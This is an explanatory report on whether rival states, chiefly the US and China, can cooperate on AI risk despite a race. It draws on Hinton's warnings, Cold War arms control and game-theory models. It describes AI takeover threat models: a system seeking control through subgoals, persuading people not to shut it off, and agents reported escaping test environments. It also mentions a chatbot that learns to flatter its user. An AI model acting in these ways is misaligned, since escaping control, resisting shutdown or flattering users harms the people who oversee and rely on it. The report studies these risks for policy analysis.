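# The "same boat" argument for joint AI risk governance, and why the race with China resists it

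## What the argument says and what the race reply says

The same-boat argument is that rival states can cooperate on artificial intelligence because an AI that escaped human control would harm all of them. Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Opponents answer with the race reply, which is that a country has to stay ahead because restraint only lets a rival reach powerful AI first. For policymakers in Washington, that rival is China.

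Hinton used the image in May 2023, days after he announced that he was leaving Google. "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," he told EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference, and he concluded that everyone ought to be able to cooperate on stopping it. But at the same event, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he called the idea of halting AI development naive, though he granted that a halt might be rational. He said that nobody can keep Google from competing with Microsoft, and that competition between countries like the United States and China makes it inevitable that someone will develop AI further.

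These remarks are more consistent than they first seem. Hinton hoped states would work together to prevent a takeover by the machines, not to stop development, which he thought inevitable. But a government can sincerely want to avoid a takeover and still fund the systems that might attempt one, and Hinton admitted he had no simple solution.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and loss of control

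Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. These models are neural networks. Engineers write only the procedure by which a network learns from data, and afterwards they have only a partial idea of what it has learned. Hinton emphasised this in an interview with the American television programme Firing Line, which 观察者网 published in Chinese translation as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

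Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In the same interview, Hinton said he used to expect it in ten or twenty years, but after talking to people inside the large technology companies, he thinks it could arrive within the next few years. He thinks so partly because AI systems have started improving AI. In the full version of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors with little human involvement.

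Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Hinton says AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", a quote Ma (2026) put in the headline of *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. His reasoning, which he had already laid out in full by 2023, starts from a system that can set its own intermediate goals. More control over its surroundings helps with almost any final goal, so a capable system will tend to seek control whatever its makers asked it to do.

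Hinton does not believe an off switch would work, because a superintelligent system would persuade the person guarding it not to press it. He told Firing Line that current systems are already about as persuasive as people and that a superintelligent one would be far more so. In Shanghai in July 2025, he compared humanity's position to that of three-year-olds among adults, as Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

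Other experts dispute this picture. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs, objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering" on a panel with Hinton in August 2026, though she rejected utopian talk too. Hinton himself told the same conference that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years. His usual estimate is a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) repeats this figure and notes that it leaves an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival. The estimate is one expert's judgement, and it matters politically that the risk is neither tiny nor close to certain. A cabinet may accept the estimate in full and still worry more about defeat by a rival if it considers that defeat likely and near.

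The United States and China matter most because they develop the most advanced AI. The Korea Times article puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity (the specialised chips that train and run the models) at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover about 90 percent of that capacity. China's models are closer in capability to American ones than its share of chips suggests. Kyle Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have models "nearly as powerful" as those of the American firms Anthropic and OpenAI.

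### Four conditions

A common danger is not enough to make two rivals hold back. They need four things, and the boat supplies only the first.

Common harm means that a disaster would hurt every state. Loss of control fairly clearly meets this condition, since nothing would confine the damage to the country whose company built the system. The condition fails if the disaster would stay local, or if a government expects its own AI to stay obedient and only its rival's to go wrong.

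Common belief means that each government thinks the harm is common and knows that the other thinks so too. If Beijing feared loss of control but Washington did not know it, American officials would mistake a sincere Chinese proposal to slow down for a trick. Agreement among scientists is not enough to establish common belief between governments. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a research article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong (2025) wrote that scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe "nodded gravely" when Hinton spoke in Shanghai, but that this apparent consensus masked a "profound paradox".

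Restraint is effective if one side's slowing down lowers the danger. If the other side or a third party builds the same system a few months later, slowing down has delayed the danger by only those few months. States would also have to know what to refrain from. In an October 2024 phone call with the Nobel Prize's website, published as *Interview* (2024), Hinton said that everybody knows the remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, and that only the political will is missing. He had no such remedy for AI.

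Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each suspects the other of cheating. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, where assurance means that each side can tell whether the other keeps its word.

How many of these conditions must hold depends on what the states want to do together. Hinton speaks most confidently about sharing discoveries. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he said in Shanghai, and he argued that any country which found a way to prevent an AI takeover would gladly share it. He suggested that each country should do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results with everyone. He told the political scientist Ian Bremmer in a programme by GZERO Media (2025) that real international cooperation might follow if computer scientists in either country worked out how to give AI something like a mother's concern for her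 baby.

Sharing of this kind requires only common harm and a modest degree of common belief, because the recipient can test the method without inspecting the other side, and neither side has to slow down. Even so, a method that makes AI reliable also makes it a better product and a better weapon, which gives a government some reason not to share it. A mutual slowdown requires all four conditions. Hinton has since moved towards this more demanding kind of cooperation. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

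### The race reply

Some versions of the race reply hardly engage with the danger, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is real. In a February 2025 speech, for example, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (excerpted in PBS, 2025).

A much better version of the race reply grants the danger. Its proponents can say that loss of control would be a catastrophe for everyone, but that the United States cannot prevent it by slowing down alone, because Chinese companies are close behind. They can add that Beijing does not share the fear and so has no motive to slow down, and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise to do so. They can also say that it would be a separate disaster if an authoritarian government held the most powerful AI. On this view, the country that cares more about safety should be in front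 and should use its lead to make AI safer. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, defends that last step. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* summarises his position as building a technological lead over China, then using the advantage to put safety first.

The point about an authoritarian victor bears on the claim that both countries face a common harm. Senator Ted Cruz put it bluntly when he contrasted American killer robots with Chinese ones, in remarks covered by CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. People who argue this way can accept that a runaway AI would hurt both countries, but they add a second disaster, defeat, which only one country would suffer. The more weight a government gives to defeat, the less the shared danger affects its decisions.

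The evidence on common belief gives the race reply some support. Chan argues that China's political leaders and AI founders do not worry as much about AI as a threat to human existence. They think runaway self-improvement is technologically a long way off because their companies have limited access to computing power. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answer about Taiwan, and a mass movement that could topple the Communist Party. But CBS News reported that Xi Jinping has himself spoken of "loss of control", and Chan sees limited signs that Beijing has begun to take large-scale threats more seriously. The evidence therefore puts the condition in doubt but does not refute it.

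Most of the political rhetoric in Washington concerns effective restraint. President Trump has warned that any effort to regulate AI would help China. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". The strength of this objection depends on how far Chinese companies are behind. If they are months behind, an American pause gives them the lead, but if a shortage of chips holds them back by years, the United States could slow down somewhat and remain first. Buchanan's proposal, by contrast, works only once the lead is long enough to allow a slowdown, and only if the leader then uses that time for safety instead of extending the lead. A politician cannot consistently say that China is about to overtake the United States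 and also promise that there is time for caution.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, argued against assurance in September 2026. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, contrasting AI with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports his remark. It also reports that an account linked to Chinese state media likewise wanted the other side to prove itself first, writing that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies equally.

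The race reply assumes that the winner can control the superintelligence it builds, or is at least more likely to than its rival. Opinions about China do not settle whether that is true. If superintelligence would escape whoever built it, the country that built it first would gain nothing and would be responsible for the disaster. Hinton roughly believes that it would escape. In August 2026, after AI agents from leading American companies had broken out of their test environments, he said "I don't believe we're going to be able to keep control of them" by outthinking them.

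### Which dangers rivals share

The two camps often mean different dangers by "AI risk", and rivals share some of these dangers more than others. Loss of control is the most fully shared, because no government would gain from it if it happened as Hinton describes.

States also share an interest in preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals, though a slightly weaker one, because a government can tolerate a group that only attacks its enemies. A model that helps someone attack a power grid or design a virus threatens any government, and Chan notes that Chinese models probably pose many of the same risks as American ones. Hinton treats misuse as a separate problem from loss of control. He wants to ban releasing the parameters of large models for anyone to run and alter, which he compared to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*.

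Rival armies can also start a war by accident, for instance if an automated system misreads a radar signal and commanders have no time to correct it. Both sides would lose, but the risk exists only because each keeps forces aimed at the other, and neither will disarm to remove it. They can still agree on narrow precautions. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, though, as The Korea Times article observes, nobody meant the agreement to end the rivalry.

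The risks that the two sides share least come from a rival's deliberate use of AI for cyberattacks, surveillance or autonomous weapons. In these cases one side gains from the other's loss, and a warning about the danger may only make the tool more attractive.

Hinton has drawn this distinction himself. On a panel at the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) in Stockholm on 5 December 2024, he took the view that states will not cooperate on autonomous weapons but will cooperate against a takeover by AI (the programme is on IVA's page *Seminar with Professor Geoffrey Hinton*). Five days later, in his *Banquet speech* at the Nobel ceremonies, Hinton (2024) again separated the short-term risks of surveillance and new weapons from the longer-term threat of losing control to beings more intelligent than people. He had pointed out at a conference in Toronto that June that rules on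 AI exempt military uses, as reported in Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*. The exemption supports his pessimism about weapons, since governments evidently do not mean to rule them out.

This is a plausible forecast of what governments want, but the dangers are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The same frontier model can write a company's software, find weaknesses in a foreign network and, if Hinton is right, one day escape its makers' control. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as tools that others could use against China's critical infrastructure. Agents from both companies had also escaped their test environments that summer. Limiting such models to prevent a takeover would also limit a weapon, so the reluctance Hinton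 expects over weapons would extend to that danger too, even though he expects governments to agree on it.

In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes a version of the same-boat argument that partly avoids this trap. He starts with alignment, the problem of making an AI's behaviour match what people want. He imagines a chatbot whose only objective is to make its user feel happier, and which learns to flatter. It does what its makers trained it to do, and the result is bad even for the user. Wong argues that people may disagree about what alignment should mean, but every account of it rules out an agent that threatens the survival of the species. He concludes that Beijing and Washington, the two leading powers in AI, have a common interest despite their rivalry.

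He then makes three proposals, none of which would require either country to slow down. The governments would set up a joint committee of officials and outside experts to maintain a list of warning signs: tests for hazardous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans. The committee would also maintain safe channels for scientists to report alarming behaviour in particular models. The governments would work together to track and neutralise AI agents developed by malicious groups outside government. Their universities would study the existential risks jointly and openly.

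The committee and the academic exchange would mainly build common belief, the condition that Chan finds weakest. The work against malicious groups addresses a danger that both governments already recognise. Since nobody has to hold back, Cammack's complaint about America slowing itself down does not apply, and Sacks's complaint about verification is much weaker. Sacks's complaint still applies in part because Wong wants the channels above all for closed models, whose workings companies keep secret, and an American official who distrusts Beijing will hesitate to let a company describe the faults of its best model to Chinese scientists.

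## Cold War agreements between rivals

David Sacks complains that the United States can neither trust China on AI nor verify what it does, and he contrasts this with the Soviet Union. His contrast understates how difficult the Cold War was. For roughly its first fifteen years, Washington had few means of checking what Moscow was building, and the two governments agreed on very little. Advocates of an AI agreement tend to cite later treaties, while sceptics cite the one that Moscow secretly broke.

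### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, believed the American nuclear lead would last no more than three or four years. They thought that after that, only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

A board of consultants, guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, designed such an agreement in early 1946. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage, worldwide, the materials, plants and processes needed to make a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the design relied more on this monopoly than on inspection. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was illegal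 without having to determine its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, presented this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 and added penalties for violations. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted the penalties to be swift, and he wanted no great power to be able to block them with its Security Council veto. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

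Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would first outlaw the weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only then would they discuss how to make sure everyone complied, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs, so under Gromyko's order it would disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the Americans still held their weapons.

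The Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky also later complained of an "international trust dominated by the United States" through its voting majority, according to a record kept by the National Library of New Zealand. The complaint had a basis, since most UN members were closer to Washington. American officials would not give up the bomb without adequate controls while Soviet troops stood in Europe and American troops were going home. The isolationist New York Daily News offered an early version of the race reply. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, the newspaper would have preferred a free atomic arms race, but thought Baruch's plan the best if there had to be a plan.

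The UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then made the vote meaningless. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* analyses Stalin's papers, which show that his position shifted somewhat in November, when he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

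Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. His account leaves unclear whether Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did or because he expected them to keep theirs. The Americans could not have known which at the time, and the two motives would have required quite different policies.

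### The hotline, 1963

The next agreement, which set up a hotline between the two governments, was far less ambitious. *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (Watt, 2023) links the hotline to the trouble they had communicating in October 1962, during the crisis over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Their delegates signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day.

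Under the 1963 hotline agreement, each government promised to maintain the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), contains few other duties. The link, popularly known as the red telephone, was a pair of telegraph circuits, one by cable and one by radio. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, it was meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack.

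The hotline required no verification, because each side would notice if it went dead and neither gave up any weapons. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider agreements would follow. Within weeks, one did, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both sides could detect such tests from a distance, and the ban left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The two governments modernised the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988, so they evidently valued it even when relations were bad. The hotline's closest AI equivalent is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026.

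### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all the nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Documents from the National Security Archive show that American officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon, or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", and Kennedy was not thinking of Soviet safety.

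In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in general terms in a public speech on arms control in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where Soviet planners could take note. People often say that the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology itself, but it is much less clear whether American officials ever passed on engineering details. There was no treaty, and Washington could not check what Soviet engineers did with the idea.

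McNaughton's description of weapon locks is still the best precedent for the sharing of safety methods that Hinton hopes for. The United States gained if Soviet weapons were harder to fire without orders, and a lock does not improve the weapon, whereas a method for making AI reliable also improves the AI. McNaughton could also describe a lock without revealing how to build one, but in AI research a description of the method may be most of what a competitor needs.

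### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan for aerial surveillance of all military installations, which Time listed among the successors to the Baruch Plan. Soviet leaders rejected it. Satellites later made surveillance possible without Soviet permission, and American researchers worked extensively on ways to check agreements without entering the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. After two and a half years of talks, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

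The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences because a side that could shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation might strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through. The physicist Garwin wrote in *Future Forces and Future Policies* (1973) that neither country could protect its population and that trying was counterproductive. The treaty limited each country to two small defensive sites, one at its capital and the other at least 800 miles away.

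The second agreement, the SALT I Interim Agreement, froze offensive forces. Neither side could start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and similar limits applied to missile submarines. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", which meant its own satellites and other sensors. In the text given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, both sides promise not to interfere with these or deliberately hide things from them. A standing commission would deal with disputes.

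The negotiators limited what satellites could count. Satellites could see missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement allowed modernisation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each. The arsenals therefore kept growing under the freeze.

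The parties also argued about compliance. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists special silos for launch control among the alleged Soviet breaches. Both governments knew the silos existed and disagreed only about whether they counted as forbidden launchers, which made this a better dispute than the one in 1946. The freeze also prepared the way for later treaties that did reduce the arsenals. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

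### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

In November 1969 the United States unilaterally announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers then deleted the ban on research and the provision for on-site verification from the British draft. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

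At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme eventually ran 40 to 50 research and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some of the plants were kept in reserve and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents.

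The West learned the details from the director of one laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989, more than seventeen years after the signing. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. His successor Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to give access to its military sites, but talks on the arrangements collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg gave his account to Congress in 2014.

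The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the American biological weapons programme was secretly continuing, even after the United States had ended it. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, is less definite and says the campaign may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Without inspections, the United States could not have proved to them that it had stopped.

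This is the strongest precedent for the race reply, since the United States kept its promise while the Soviet Union used the promise as cover for cheating. But the cheating did not win the Soviet Union the Cold War. Its biological weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and the Americans still had a nuclear deterrent, so they could withstand being deceived. Anyone who expects powerful AI to give its owner a decisive advantage will say that a country could not withstand being deceived about AI.

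### Order and timing

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline almost nine years before they signed the first SALT agreements, too long a gap to say that one led to the other. Verification mattered more than communication. The Baruch Plan failed because it required controls that the Soviet Union would not accept. The SALT negotiators agreed only to limits that each side could verify on its own. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention gave up on verification, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty from the start.

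Fear is a less reliable predictor of agreement. The Cuban Missile Crisis led to the hotline within a year, but Hiroshima led only to a failed plan for international control of atomic energy, and no comparable shock came just before the 1972 agreements. Fear seems to help most when an agreement requires little of either side and doesn't depend on trust.

Accidental war and unauthorised launch are the nuclear dangers most like loss of control of AI, because neither government wanted them. The hotline and the locks addressed these dangers without requiring either country to give up a weapon or slow its arms programme. They are good precedents for warnings and shared safety research. A mutual slowdown in AI would be closer to SALT, which depended on satellites to verify compliance.

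### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments controlled the weapons covered by all these agreements, so the people who signed could give orders to the people who did the work. But private companies build most frontier AI, so Washington and Beijing would each have to bind their own firms before they could promise anything about it.

AI also has ordinary uses on a scale that nuclear materials never had. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless atomic work was "not hard and fast", but very few people needed enriched uranium, whereas businesses and households use AI every day. A data center looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Arms control failed worst in biology, which is the closer comparison because a laboratory that works on vaccines can also work on weapons.

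Software is also easy to copy. Baruch called control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan", because nobody can make a bomb without uranium or thorium. A trained model is a set of files, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because its parameters are public. The specialised chips that train models are more like uranium, which is why many proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements start with them.

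Finally, nobody in 1946 doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city; Baruch and Gromyko disagreed about who should disarm first. Experts still disagree about whether AI will escape human control, and no event has settled the question as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Such an event might not make agreement easier, though. Hiroshima showed how terrible the bomb was, but also how powerful, and Stalin started his crash programme that same month.

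## Models of a race: when a shared danger restrains rivals

Gromyko's account does not show which of two game-theory models fits Stalin's situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side races only if it expects the other to.

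Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, devised the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) illustrates it with two captured criminals, each of whom can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. The race reply usually describes a game of this kind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma as supporters of racing see them, but they reject that view of the payoffs. They argue that supporters may overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. The second objection does not apply in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the rival races whatever the other side does.

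### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short model that much later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 that takes every precaution scores −0.1 and loses to a team with capability 0.4 that takes hardly any (s = 0.1), which scores 0.3.

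From then on, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving every team 0 after a disaster assumes that it hurts them all equally. The teams cut corners even though the model assumes this shared harm.

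The maximum μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. The weakest team can beat the strongest this way if μ is 0.5, but almost never if μ is 10.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than another team winning, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en).

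If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', weaker teams take more risk, and a team's safety level is x/(en − e + 1). If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It gains nothing from doing so if the leader's level is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of the three cases. The resulting chances of disaster are as follows, where k = en − e + 1.

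| What teams know | Chance of disaster | When skill matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) | 0, once μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) | kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ), once μ ≥ k |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), once μ ≥ e |

Putting numbers into these formulas gives an idea of the sizes involved.

| Teams, enmity, μ | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
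|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the danger, and so does a larger role for skill. Adding teams usually raises the danger, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then a reckless winner can emerge only if every team is weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

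Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to drop precautions. At maximum enmity, knowing everyone's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. At lower enmity, knowing only one's own can be more dangerous, as in the third row of the table.

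This counts against the same-boat argument less than it appears to. The argument needs each side to know what the other is doing, but for assurance that means knowing whether the other is keeping a promise. The information in the model is only about how capable the other teams are, and no team can make a promise or even decline to race. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since an inspector who checks that a laboratory has stopped will probably also learn how far it had got.

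### A worked example with two states

The following example, including its numbers, was invented for this report. Two states each choose between restraint and racing. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each state, winning the race is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to both. If only one state races, it causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise wins. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is r, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Each state then has the following expected payoffs.

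| The state's choice | Rival is restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 6 | −20q |
| Racing | 10 − 30q | 5 − 25r |

Racing against a restrained rival is the better choice only if 10 − 30q is more than 6, so q must be below 13.3 percent. If r equals q, racing against a racing rival is the better choice at any q below 100 percent. Below 13.3 percent, the two states therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does and both end up with less than 6.

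Above 13.3 percent, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if r equals q, mutual racing is still stable, because a state that stops alone gives up its half chance of winning without reducing the danger. Since mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, the states face an assurance problem.

The result changes if two racers are more dangerous than one, for instance because competition makes both careless. If r is 2q, a state facing a racing rival expects 5 − 50q from racing and −20q from restraint, so restraint is better once q passes 16.7 percent. The states face an assurance problem only when q is between 13.3 and 16.7 percent. Above that range, each would hold back even if the other raced.

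A shared danger therefore removes the temptation to race before it removes the fear of being the only one to stop. Politicians who warn about China are often talking about that fear, and evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't resolve it unless it also shows that everyone would be safer if one side stopped.

Making the catastrophe worse doesn't necessarily restrain rivals either. If r equals q and the rival is racing, the loss from a catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, whether it is 20 or 20,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Under standard theory, investors should wait when a mistake would be very costly. But if the winner gains a sizeable advantage, the players race "regardless of how large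 the catastrophe is". The worked example suggests this is too pessimistic as a general rule. Against a rival that is holding back, the loss doesn't cancel, and raising it from 20 to 100 lowers the point at which racing stops being worthwhile from 13.3 to 3.6 percent.

The values assigned to winning and losing matter just as much. If winning is worth 20 instead of 10, the temptation to race against a restrained rival lasts until q reaches 35 percent. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, that temptation still ends at 13.3 percent, but racing is the better response to a rival that races, even when r is 2q, unless a catastrophe is certain. A government that considers defeat by an authoritarian rival as bad as a catastrophe can therefore agree to mutual restraint, but it will not stop first.

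Now suppose the two states disagree about q. State A puts it at 5 percent and state B at 30 percent, with r equal to q. If B holds back, A expects 8.5 from racing and 6 from holding back. If B races, A expects 3.75 from racing and −1 from holding back. So A races whatever B does. B would much prefer mutual restraint, but it knows A will race, and it then expects −2.5 from racing and −6 from holding back, so both race. If r is instead 2q, B holds back and A races alone.

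If B is right about the danger, A is making a mistake, because racing alone is worth 1 to A, not 8.5. B could try to convince A of this, but A has a reason not to listen, because B would benefit from frightening A into stopping even if B were only pretending to be afraid. In Chan's account of Chinese leaders, Beijing is the less worried state, though Vance's remark about hand-wringing suggests that it could instead be Washington.

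### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing tend to assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and suppose that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They argue that a race under these assumptions is so dangerous that the game must be an assurance problem.

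One danger is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack its rival's data centers or chip factories before the rival finishes its AI project. The leader could avoid this danger only if it could hide its project, or if its rival didn't understand what was coming or thought it might win the race itself. A rival would think it might win only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

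A wargame that Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024 lends some support to Katzke and Futerman. When players simulated a race to transformative AI, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This shows what people playing governments consider reasonable, but it can't be used to estimate how likely real governments are to do the same.

The next danger they describe is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped. Gaining such an advantage would require a sudden leap, since slow progress would let other states keep up, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Finally, they argue that even an obedient superintelligence could destroy democracy in the country that built it, because the few people in charge of it would be stronger than every domestic institution. This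 challenges the argument that America should win the race in order to protect democracy.

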